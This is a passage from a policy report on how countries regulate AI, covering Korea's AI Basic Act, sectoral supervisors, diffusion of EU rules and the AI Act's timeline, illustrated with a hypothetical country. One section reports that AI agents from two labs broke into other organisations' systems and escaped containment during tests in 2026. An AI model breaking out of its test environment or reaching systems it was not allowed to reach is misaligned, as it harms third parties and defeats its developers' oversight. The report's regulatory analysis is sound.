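Korea's draft notice would also require companies to report safety incidents, a duty that Schwab and colleagues found missing outside the EU. A company would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning about it, then describe its first response within 7 days of that report and the outcome within 15. An earlier draft allowed 7 days for the first report, according to Baker Botts.

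BSA wants more time to report incidents, noting that the EU generally allows 15 days for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, with shorter limits for the worst cases. Some of its members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in longer deadlines. BSA's argument about definitions is stronger. The draft treats any risk that turns into harm as an incident, so a company could reduce its reporting by listing fewer risks.

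In comments submitted on 24 August 2026, when the notice was still a draft, BSA asked the ministry to wait for a group of experts that has been reviewing the whole act since March. On 6 November a national AI committee decided that the government should amend the act and existing laws before writing new ones (김, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, 2026). Defence and security, which the act excludes, will get separate legislation. The aim is to stop AI laws from overlapping and conflicting, according to 서울신문's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026).

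One set of amendments had already taken effect on 21 July. They require public bodies to give AI products and services priority consideration, and they provide support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Korea is therefore encouraging its public offices to use more AI while it is still deciding how to regulate that use.

### A bank that provides loans, not AI

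Korea's act has a second strict category, "high-impact AI", which depends on how an organisation uses a system. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of these systems must have a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene, and records of their safety measures. They must also try to assess the effect on basic rights before they build the AI into a product.

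The category may cover very little. When the act took effect, the government said no domestic service belonged in the category, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Officials took the category to mean fully automated systems in critical fields such as energy, transport and finance, and expected that highly autonomous cars might qualify later. On that reading, the category would exclude Halvia's discharge-summary tool, because a doctor is supposed to read each draft.

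It is also unclear which organisations the act binds. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it covers companies that develop and provide AI, and companies that use a developer's AI to provide products or services. Korean lawyers translate the second group as "deployers", but the description fits the Halvian software firm better than the hospital.

The lawyer Kang Ji-won described a possible gap in South Korea's AI Basic Act at a seminar in Seoul in November, 김 reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026). A bank that screens loan applications with its own AI could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the act. It might then not have to tell applicants that it uses AI, and applicants who don't know can't easily challenge the result. Kang asked the government to rule out this argument, but did not say that it would succeed.

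The Halvian tax office could make the same argument, because its own engineers built the tool that picks returns to audit. Robodebt was also a department's own tool, used on the public. A law about deployers would miss such cases if it covered only those who supply AI to someone else.

Victims may also struggle to get compensation. Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher for the Korean parliament, told the seminar that the act doesn't adequately divide responsibility between developers and operators or address damages. Jung still advised parliament to study the costs and benefits before adding rules.

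### Guidance in the United Kingdom and Japan

Schwab and colleagues found 44 provisions in sixteen UK documents, but only twelve of the provisions are binding. All twelve come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

Britain mainly contributes expertise. Its AI Security Institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and it has no power to order fixes. Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Halvia would learn from an institute like Britain's, but it would still need someone with the power to make a hospital or supplier respond to its findings.

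None of Japan's 25 provisions is binding. They include a June 2026 guideline for government purchasing, under which suppliers must complete check sheets and test a generative AI system before release and again after a major update to the model. The guideline applies only to those who sell to the government, but retesting can catch problems that a single test before purchase would miss.

Japanese companies may treat such guidance as compulsory. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that recipients take ministry guidance to mean "obey", citing the screening of telecoms suppliers. In Chile, businesses at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. The 22% figure may understate how much companies have to do, but the researchers have interviews like these for only a few countries, so the size of any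 understatement is unknown.

Switzerland is the extreme case of a country that relies on others. Schwab and colleagues found a single qualifying document there, which contains prohibitions but doesn't define general-purpose AI and isn't binding. Swiss hospitals may still benefit from work that developers do to satisfy the EU. But EU law requires the developer of a powerful model to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the Swiss government has no right of its own to receive those reports.

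### Four ambitious bills

Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding duties in the sample, but none has passed its bill. Several of the bills resemble EU law and may have been copied from it, but domestic politics has affected their progress more so far.

Brazil's general AI bill has been before its legislature since 2023, and Chile's since 2024. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect Chile's bill to go further in its present form. Universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

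African AI bills have become more detailed. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a 2023 Nigerian bill that required risk assessment without sorting risks into levels, and a 2023 Kenyan bill that would have licensed AI and robotics through a professional society. Critics said the Kenyan bill lacked effective enforcement. Kenya's 2026 bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Both that bill and a 2025 Nigerian bill would have a regulator accredit independent AI auditors.

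Schwab and colleagues say that the four bills would combine duties to assess risks, test models and report incidents, but their own records suggest that only Brazil's would impose all three. They found no reporting duty in Chile or Nigeria, and in Kenya they found only a promise in the national strategy to set up a reporting channel. Even if all four bills became law, most of these countries would still not require developers to report serious incidents.

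### Why bank supervisors can act without a new law

A quarter of the provisions in the sample, 97 of 382, come from documents that each cover a single sector. Financial services has the most, with 21 provisions in five documents from the UAE, South Korea, the UK, Israel and India. None of the five is a statute, but 15 of the 21 provisions are what Schwab and colleagues call enforceable soft law, meaning recommendations from a body with power over those who receive them. The whole sample has only 55 such provisions. India's document contains none of the 15 because an advisory committee wrote it.

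The supervisor has influence over banks because it already has a list of them, questions them regularly, and can put pressure on any that ignore its advice. The UAE's central bank used this position to require that qualified external reviewers check the cybersecurity of outside AI suppliers every year. Halvia's banking supervisor could do the same next month, without waiting for parliament or having any power over the Chinese developer.

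But a supervisor usually receives reports only about events that its older rules cover. Halvia's banks use their Chinese model to sort customer complaints. Suppose fine-tuning has taught it to mark complaints in a minority language as spam, and 3,000 customers get no reply for six months. This involves no fraud, data leak or service outage, so a duty to report only those events would not apply.

Some authorities have extended existing reporting rules to cover AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when generative AI or a faked recording gives them grounds for suspicion. India's cybersecurity agency includes AI-assisted attacks among the events that organisations must report within six hours. Korean financial guidelines cover AI incidents that could threaten the wider financial system, including those that have not happened yet, but the guidelines are voluntary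 and set no penalty. None of these changes would reveal the ignored complaints.

Separate supervisors can also miss a shared cause. If an update to the American model made hospital summaries and tax audits less accurate in the same week, Halvia's health authority might hear only about the summaries and its finance ministry only about the audits. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample whose job is to compare reports across models and services. Banking regulators in some places already require firms to look for common causes behind their own incidents, and Halvia could assign someone to do the same across government.

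Sectoral rules rarely cover the model itself. Only four of the 97 provisions concern testing a developer's own model, three in Singapore and one in the UK, and none of the four is enforceable. Coverage also depends on which sectors have an active supervisor. The nine sectors in the sample include finance, health, elections and the courts, but not welfare, where Robodebt caused harm. General rules can fill that gap. New South Wales in Australia requires its agencies to use an assessment framework that covers all kinds of government AI and includes, for example, a question about whether staff can shut a system down.

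Most of the authorities doing this work existed before they took up AI. Of the 144 that Schwab and colleagues list, governments created only 31 specifically for AI, and only four of those have enforcement powers. One of the four is only proposed, in Kenya's bill. A country that has its banking and health supervisors regulate AI gets officials who already know how to inspect and punish, though they may know little about models.

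### Do the most exposed countries have the strictest rules?

If governments matched strictness to local use, the countries that use the most AI would have the most binding rules. Microsoft's estimates of AI use among working-age people in early 2026 allow a rough comparison.

| Country | People using AI | Relevant provisions | Binding provisions in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 32 | 2, both in a Dubai financial district |
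| Singapore | 63.4% | 27 | No more than 8 |
| France | 47.8% | 15, together with Germany | None of its own; 26 from the EU |
| Israel | 38.1% | 8 | None |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 16 | 8 |
| Japan | 22.5% | 25 | None |

There is no clear pattern between how much a country uses AI and how many binding provisions it has. Emiratis use AI about twice as much as Koreans, but the UAE has a quarter as many binding provisions, two in all, and both apply only in the Dubai financial district. Japan has more provisions than Korea and uses less AI. Singapore, which has one of the highest scores for work that AI could take over, mostly publishes testing methods and lets organisations decide whether to use them.

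The table is evidence against the assumption that countries regulate AI more strictly simply because their people use it more. EU membership explains more about France's rules than French workers' use of AI does. But six countries are too few to settle the question, and the number of provisions is a crude measure of strictness. An Emirati bank that could lose its licence for ignoring guidance, for example, may face more pressure than the count reflects. National use is also a poor guide to the danger of a particular service, so a government could sensibly choose not to base its rules on it.

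Schwab and colleagues also suggest that countries with smaller AI industries may be more ambitious regulators. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile drafted demanding duties, while richer countries such as Japan, Singapore and Canada preferred voluntary approaches. A Canadian expert said Canada prefers sectoral rules because its priority is turning research into business. Governments may well hesitate to burden their own AI companies, and a government without any gives up less by writing a strict bill.

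The researchers present this as a question for further study, and their evidence is weak. The four countries rank 12th, 14th, 17th and 19th among the nineteen that the researchers scored, but the score combines AI with factors such as military spending, minerals and diplomacy, so it doesn't measure the size of an AI industry. South Africa and Peru also rank low, and neither has drafted anything comparable. Proposing a strict law is also much easier than enforcing one. The pattern disappears among laws in force, since Korea has binding duties for developers while Kenya, Nigeria and Chile have none.

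## Do countries copy each other's AI laws?

If Halvia's parliament decided to write an AI law, its lawyers would probably start by reading the European one, as lawyers in Brazil, Chile and South Korea seem to have done. Laws can resemble each other for several reasons, and the reason affects how long a borrowed rule will last. A government has grounds for keeping a rule it copied because it worked elsewhere, but it may drop one it copied to please a trading partner when that partner's government changes.

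### Four ways a policy can spread

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's policy choice changes the choices of others. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) tried to explain why privatisation, open capital markets and democracy spread so widely in the late twentieth century. They describe four mechanisms and the evidence each should leave.

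Under coercion, a powerful country, or an organisation it influences, changes a weaker country's incentives. For example, an international lender might refuse a loan until the government sells its railways. To show coercion, a researcher has to identify the powerful party, show that it wanted the policy, and find out how it applied pressure.

Competition spreads policies between countries that are roughly equal. If one country makes itself cheaper for investors or exporters, its rivals follow for fear of losing business. Each country should therefore respond more to its closest competitors than to the strongest power. One study introduced by Simmons and colleagues found that developing countries were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors once their main competitors had signed.

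Learning means evidence from abroad changes what a government believes, so policies that succeed should spread faster than policies that fail. But governments can still learn the wrong lesson. Another study found that rich countries acted on evidence that cutting public employment helped the economy, but gave little weight to evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

In emulation, a government adopts a policy because experts recommend it or because countries it admires have it, even without evidence that the policy works. Many developing countries, for example, ratified international treaties on welfare rights without the money to carry them out, and ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries.

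### Why similar laws do not prove copying

Simmons and colleagues start by assuming that governments decide independently, then ask whether diffusion explains the facts better. Independent governments can still make similar choices if the same event affects all of them. For AI, the obvious event is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It led EU legislators to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft law that had sorted AI by its uses. A country that wrote rules for chatbots in 2023 may have been reacting to ChatGPT, just as the EU was.

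Two laws can also look alike because they share a source. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, notes that the EU took the AI Act's definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A Halvian bill with that definition could have taken it from either. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) raises a similar problem with the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems, which may look alike because officials everywhere face the same administrative problems and have few words for describing AI.

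A worked example shows how little a general resemblance proves. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that Halvia's drafters copied the EU and that they worked alone. The bill sorts AI uses by risk, as 90% of copied bills and 60% of independent ones would. The chance that the drafters copied rises only from 50% to 60%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6$$

Now suppose the bill also requires approval by a "notified body", the EU's name for an outside assessor that a member state has notified to the European Commission. Halvia isn't a member state, so the term doesn't fit its law. Odd details like this are much better evidence of copying than shared ideas are. If 40% of copied bills would contain this slip but only 2% of independent ones would, the chance that the bill was copied rises to about 97%.

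Researchers in the United States have looked for copying by comparing texts. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts identical five-, eight- and ten-word phrases in states' guidance for schools, and gives an example of copying that involves West Virginia, Utah and a template from the group TeachAI. The counts don't show who copied whom. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* covers more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025 and finds that copying between states is rare and mostly limited to definitions. The ACLU's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) compares bills with model bills written by interest groups. It finds that far fewer bills resembled the software company Workday's model bill in 2025 than in 2024.

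Nobody appears to have tested national AI laws for copying by looking for shared phrases, or mapped the networks through which the laws might spread. Laws in different languages would be harder to compare because they share no phrases. A project at Cambridge's Bennett School is studying how AI policies spread between countries. The evidence so far is mainly comparisons by legal scholars, who can identify similar provisions but can seldom show where a drafter found them.

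### Four things people call the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set rules for the world through the size of its market. Bradford was thinking mainly of the de facto effect, in which companies apply European rules everywhere, rather than the de jure effect, in which other states copy EU law. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* finds that people use the term too loosely and distinguishes four effects.

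| Effect | What happens | Example in Halvia |
|---|---|---|
| Extraterritorial application | EU law binds companies outside the EU for effects inside it | The software firm sells its summary tool to Austrian hospitals and has to follow EU law there |
| Legislative emulation | Another parliament adopts much of an EU law | Halvia passes its own version, and Halvian inspectors enforce it |
| Corporate adoption | A company chooses to apply EU rules worldwide | The American developer gives Halvian customers the documents it wrote for Europe |
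| International agreements and standards | The EU gets its ideas into a treaty or technical standard that others then adopt | Halvia joins a treaty that EU negotiators helped to write |

These effects give Halvia different powers. If the American developer stops sharing its European documents, Halvia has no grounds for complaint, because the developer was sharing them voluntarily. If Halvia has copied the European duty, its authorities can demand the documents, though they may struggle to enforce this.

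A treaty could lead several countries to pass similar laws without any of them copying the AI Act. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Almada says the EU arguably used the negotiations to influence other countries.

Greenleaf treats Chile's AI bill as an example of imitating foreign law, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as the main precedent for such imitation. Brazil's data protection law drew on it. Countries had a practical reason to match the GDPR, because similar rules helped personal data flow to and from Europe. The AI Act offers no comparable benefit. A Halvian firm that sells AI in Austria has to follow European law whether or not Halvia copies the act, so copying it would do little for the firm. That is one reason to expect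 fewer copies of the AI Act than of the GDPR.

### Export or mutual learning?

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects the AI Act's influence abroad to look more like mutual learning than one-way export. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance" describes this kind of learning. Independent governments face a shared problem that none of them knows how to solve, so each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems to suit it. The EU and South Korea, for example, would then learn from each other.

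Crum's first reason is that governments are still unsure what harms AI will cause and how to prevent them, whereas the GDPR built on decades of privacy law. Crum also thinks that companies can adapt AI applications to each country more easily than they can adapt online platforms. If so, the EU has less influence over companies, which makes its AI law a less persuasive model for other legislators.

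The other reason is the text of the act. It contains some definite rules, such as a list of banned uses and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, but much of the rest sets up procedures and leaves technical standards for later. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while an office in the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Crum expects other countries to borrow the bans but doubts that any would reproduce the whole structure.

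Crum makes this prediction without using country cases. In August 2025, Crum considered it too early to test the act's influence. The argument about adaptable products is stronger for applications, such as the summary tool, than for the few frontier models they rely on. South Korea's act, which took effect after Crum wrote, offers a partial test.

### What South Korea, Brazil, Kenya and Guatemala borrowed

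South Korea reproduced more of the EU AI Act's structure than one would expect from Crum's argument. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) treats the Korean act's "high-impact" category as equivalent to the EU's high-risk one, and both laws have separate duties for the most powerful models. But Korea loosened both parts. Almada places Korea among the countries that focused on innovation and avoided the EU's stricter requirements.

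Even Korea's threshold for powerful models has mixed origins, since it measures computation as the EU does but uses the number in Californian law. Domestic politics also shaped Korea's act, which merged 19 bills that members introduced after a new National Assembly began in May 2024. EU governments gave their AI Act final approval that month, so the timing fits both European influence and the Korean electoral calendar.

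The evidence best supports the view that Korea borrowed selectively, with some influence from competition, since a government that hopes to build its own AI industry has a reason to keep legal duties light. It doesn't support learning from results, because the EU had barely begun to apply its act when Korea passed its own in December 2024, and nobody yet knew whether the European rules worked.

Brazil's bill is a clearer case of borrowing. According to Almada, it starts from a framework inspired by the AI Act and tries to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights. It would also require developers to pay the owners of copyrighted work, which the EU's act does not, as Caldero (2026) explains in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*. If Brazil were mainly competing for AI investment, it would be odd to add costs that Europe doesn't impose. Emulation, helped by Brazil's experience of copying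 the GDPR, is a better explanation.

Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto (2026), in *The Rise of AI Authorities?*, expect Latin American AI laws to follow the path of the region's data protection laws, where parliaments adopt broad statutes on the European model and local budgets and institutions then reshape them. Brazil, for example, couldn't take its supervisory system directly from a European text. Only the executive can propose new administrative bodies there, so the government had to send Congress a second bill in December 2025, according to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*.

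Congress may still change or abandon the Brazilian bill. In June 2026 the president of the lower house delayed the vote until he had a deal with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later Congress put the vote off until after the elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*).

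Kenya's first proposal, a licensing scheme, owed little to Europe. The 2026 bill's move to a commissioner and auditors could reflect European influence. But critics had already complained of weak enforcement, which is itself a good reason to create a commissioner. Without the drafters' papers, we can't tell the two explanations apart.

A study of Brazil and Chile alone would overstate how often Europe's example leads to legislation, so researchers also need to study countries that copied nothing, such as Guatemala. Its legislators could read the AI Act as easily as Brazil's could, but Silva and Garcia, in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Latin America*, found no AI law on its legislature's website. They did not count government decrees, so Guatemala may have other rules.

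Silva and Garcia's wider results also weaken the case for a Brussels effect. They classified 124 bills from ten countries, 94 of them Brazilian, and found 44 criminal bills and 41 regulatory ones. The bills protect children more often than any other specific group, mainly against sexual images. Legislators who want to punish people for making fake images are probably reacting to the images, since the AI Act is not a criminal code. Silva and Garcia found that the bills' terms were converging with international ones, but could not tell whether the EU was the cause. They also compared the bills' concepts against the AI Act's definition of AI, which may have made the bills look more European.

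European ideas have reached many Latin American AI bills, but few of those bills have become law, which helps explain why accounts of the region conflict. Deslandes (2026), in the International Bar Association article *Artificial intelligence*, describes Latin America as following the EU's model. IAPP's *Latin America unlikely to see EU-style AI regulation, practitioners say* reports that practitioners at a 2025 conference thought European-style regulation was unlikely to be adopted there. At that time, only Peru had passed an AI law in the region.

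### Copying a law written for products

A country that copies the AI Act may also copy its weaknesses. Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued in 2024 that the act tries to protect fundamental rights with product safety tools that are too limited for the job. As Crum summarises their argument, the act could become a global standard and spread an approach that fails to protect those rights, or even helps undermine them.

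Product-safety law sets technical requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a product. It usually measures risk by multiplying the probability of an accident by its severity, which works well for products like toasters. Suppose the Halvian tax office's tool selects 2% of immigrants for an audit but only 1% of other taxpayers, although both groups make the same number of mistakes. Among 100,000 immigrants, that means 1,000 extra letters, or 5,000 hours if each letter takes five hours to deal with. The total would be the same if the tool had picked 1,000 extra people at random, so counting lost hours misses the main complaint, which is that the state singled out immigrants.

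The EU used this approach because its member states have given it only limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights. Halvia's parliament has no such limit, so it could give every taxpayer a right to an explanation, an appeal to a person and compensation. If it copied the European text, it would restrict its own law for a reason that doesn't apply to Halvia.

Brazil's legislators added rights to the European framework, so copying it doesn't have to weaken protection. Almada and Radu's warning therefore applies most to countries that copy because they lack the staff to write their own law. The AI Act also bans some uses, and a country that copies those bans gets protection that doesn't depend on calculating risk.

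### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

Governments can also press others to weaken their AI rules. Crum writes that after Donald Trump's re-election the US government identified closely with the interests of American technology companies and objected to the EU enforcing its digital laws. Almada cites a presidential action in early 2025 that signalled an interest in resisting European rules the administration considered unfair. European companies and politicians also complained, and in 2025 the Commission considered pausing the AI Act.

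This meets part of Simmons and colleagues' test for coercion, because a powerful party has a known preference. Showing the effect on smaller countries is harder, because there is no record of bills that governments were too frightened to introduce. Neither Crum nor Almada documents a small country that dropped an AI bill under American pressure, so the danger to Halvia is an inference. But if the EU hesitated, a country of six million people that exports to the United States would find it harder to refuse.

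Such pressure probably also depends on whom a law binds. Requiring Halvian doctors to read every discharge summary costs American companies almost nothing, but requiring the American developer to test its model and report incidents to Halvia costs it money and sets an example for other countries. Purchasing conditions fall in between, because they bind only Halvian hospitals but can exclude an American supplier. Trade pressure therefore gives a small country another reason to regulate deployers first.

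China's influence is harder to trace. China and the EU's member states supported a statement on AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement shares many of the AI Act's concerns but doesn't cite the act, and a government can sign such a text without changing any law. Crum thought China had since become less interested in regulatory cooperation because the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek had made it more confident, but that judgement dates from mid-2025. Bradford sees China's state-centred approach gaining ground mainly outside democracies. Neither Crum nor Almada gives an example of a country copying a Chinese AI law.

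China might instead influence other countries' rules by supplying their AI. Halvia's banks already run a Chinese model. If its ports and power stations also came to depend on Chinese AI, its government might hesitate to ban a supplier it couldn't replace, regardless of any international agreements it had signed.

### What happens when the original changes

The EU amended its act in 2026, after several countries had begun drafting laws based on the original. Countries that copy the act then have to decide whether to adopt the changes. If Halvia had copied the old text, its hospitals could face duties that European hospitals no longer had. If its law had simply referred to European rules "as amended", the EU could weaken Halvia's protections without a vote in Halvia's parliament.

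When the EU changes course, what a country that copied its law does next probably depends on why it copied. A country that wanted to look European will tend to follow the EU. One whose companies compete with European firms will hear complaints from its own companies. One that copied in order to learn should ask why the EU changed course, because the lesson depends on whether the rule proved useless or companies lobbied against it.

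Timing can rule out some explanations. The practitioners who described Brazil's bill as toned down were speaking in spring 2025, before the Commission's possible pause became news, so that news can't have caused the change. Simpson's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker highlights and takeaways* describes a recent trend towards loosening limits on AI for the sake of competition and innovation. Governments may be copying each other, or each may separately fear falling behind, and it is as hard to tell which when countries deregulate as when they regulate.

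### A European law with ten inspectors

The EU wrote its AI Act for a union with 27 national administrations and a central office for general-purpose models. Saverino and colleagues consider it too complex and demanding to be a template for every country. Almada adds that many countries may lack the technical and legal experts to carry out its rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

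Suppose Halvia copied the high-risk rules and they covered 300 systems, each of which changes twice a year. Halvia has ten inspectors, who each work 44 weeks a year and need three weeks to review a version properly. They could finish about 147 reviews a year while 600 new versions arrived, so about three-quarters of the versions would go unchecked. The act mostly lets suppliers certify their own high-risk systems, so these versions could be certified without anyone having read the files behind the certificates. Halvia would be like the countries that ratified welfare treaties they couldn't afford.

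A narrower law would suit Halvia better. If the duties covered only the 30 services where a mistake could cost someone their health, home or income, inspectors would receive 60 versions a year. They could review every one and have more than half their time left for visits and complaints. The rules for general-purpose models would be harder to scale down, because Halvia has no equivalent of the EU's central office and the developers are abroad.

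Halvia could still copy Europe's definitions. If its law uses the same terms as the EU's, a hospital can ask a supplier for documents the supplier has already prepared, and a Halvian inspector can compare findings with an Austrian one. Almada warns that shared concepts also create a risk of "regulatory monocultures". If many laws rely on one definition and a new kind of AI falls outside it, none of them covers it. Halvia's parliament could guard against this by letting the health authority add any tool that starts to affect patients to the list of regulated services, even if the tool doesn't fit the European definition.

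## Do AI companies apply European rules outside Europe?

Halvia could benefit from European rules without copying them. If the American developer finds it cheaper to sell one model everywhere than to keep a separate one for Europe, Halvian hospitals will get a model shaped by European law. Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect explains when companies do this. Applying it to AI requires knowing what the EU's AI Act obliges companies to do and which of those obligations have taken effect.

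### What the act asks of developers and deployers

Article 53 of the act covers every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The developer must document how it built and tested the model, inform firms that build products on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to know about the EU AI code of practice* lists these duties as assessing and reducing risks, reporting, and cybersecurity.

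A deployer's duties depend mainly on what it uses AI for. The act treats uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits as high-risk. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs. Public bodies and some companies must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start using it. An Austrian welfare office that used AI to reclaim benefits would have all these duties. The act might not have covered Robodebt, because dividing a year's income by 26 hardly counts as AI.

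The Commission, which supervises model developers, can fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales, which would be €600 million for a company that sells €20 billion a year. The 7% maximum cited in many summaries of the act applies to banned uses of AI.

### Which duties have started

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
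| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the duties on model developers; the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale in August |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on developers of models already on the market before August 2025 |
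| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, previously due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, previously due on 2 August 2027 |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up supervisory authorities, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act. The regulation also weakened some duties. For example, organisations once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures that support such understanding. A supplier that puts a high-risk system on the European market before the deadline can generally keep selling identical copies until it significantly changes the design, which gives suppliers a reason to launch early and avoid significant changes.

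The amendments did not change the dates for model developers, so the delay affects only deployers and the firms that supply them. The act will not require any European hospital to oversee a high-risk system before December 2027. If Halvia orders its doctors next spring to read every discharge summary, its rule will be in force well before the European one.

### A voluntary code for a binding law

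The act requires model developers to reduce systemic risk but gives little detail on how. To fill that gap, the Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, after nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025). The code has three chapters, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is for developers of models with systemic risk.

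Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law. Signatories aren't presumed to comply either, and the amending regulation describes the legal effect of such codes as limited.

*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari) reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of the code to keep their access to the European market. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Anthropic but no Chinese developer. The code may therefore do more for Halvia's hospitals, which use an American model, than for its banks.

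### The first test of enforcement

The Commission gained its powers over model developers just after the accidents of summer 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in mid-October that the Commission had asked both companies for details of the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

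Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal case or fined anyone under these powers.

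The act exempts research, which may cover these incidents because both companies' agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disputed in October that the act reaches that far.

The outcome matters to Halvia more than most European decisions would. A developer can prepare documents only for Europe, but it can't easily contain its agents in a way that protects only Europe, because an agent that reaches the open internet can reach a server anywhere. If the Commission wins, the better containment it obtains should also protect Halvian websites, but if the exemption covers these tests, the act protects nobody from them.

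### Bradford's conditions

Bradford's theory, which Almada outlines in Network Law Review, has five conditions, and AI meets some better than others. The EU market must be too valuable to leave, and the EU must be able to write and enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, and companies must be unable to escape them by moving. One version of the product must be cheaper to offer than several.

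The EU has about 450 million consumers, and the large American developers want to sell to them. But a company can sell in Europe without offering every feature there. *Navigating Europe's AI code of practice before the clock runs out*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, describes several large technology companies that held back product features because they were unsure how to comply. When that happens, Europeans go without the feature, and Halvians get a version that was not adapted to European rules.

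The EU needed extra time because its standards and authorities weren't ready, and the amending regulation calls on the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent expert staff. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European specialists in two rounds in mid-2024. The specialists agreed that whether AI rules last would depend more on enforcement than on scope or technical detail, though hardly any of them worked in industry. Schwab and colleagues summarise Leicht as arguing that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, a claim the investigations will test.

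The EU has the strictest binding duties for model developers among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, so it meets the strictness condition relative to most of the world. The case is weaker for deployers until the high-risk duties take effect.

A factory owner can avoid a local pollution rule by moving production. The AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so OpenAI could not avoid it by moving its headquarters from California to Halvia. Testing is easier to move, since a developer can test an unreleased model anywhere. Customers could also leave if compliance made AI worse or more expensive, which would shrink the European market and weaken companies' reason to comply. That seems unlikely for demanding business users, since Anthropic's business customers were only weakly sensitive to price.

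### One version or two

The last condition is called non-divisibility, and it decides most of the argument about AI. Let $F$ be the yearly cost of running a second, laxer version for the rest of the world, and $S$ the money that the laxer version would save or earn there. A company that already complies in Europe will apply the European rule everywhere if

$$F > S$$

Here are four European requirements, with invented costs for the American developer.

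| Requirement | Cost of a second version ($F$) | Gain from the weaker standard ($S$) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | €30 million to train, test, host and update another model | €5 million from customers who dislike refusals | One model worldwide |
| Give each business customer full documents and answer its questions | €200,000 for another contract and a separate help desk | €6 million (2,000 customers at €3,000 each) | Two tiers |
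| Run a second program that checks every answer | €100,000 to switch it off by country | €4 million in computing costs | Two tiers |
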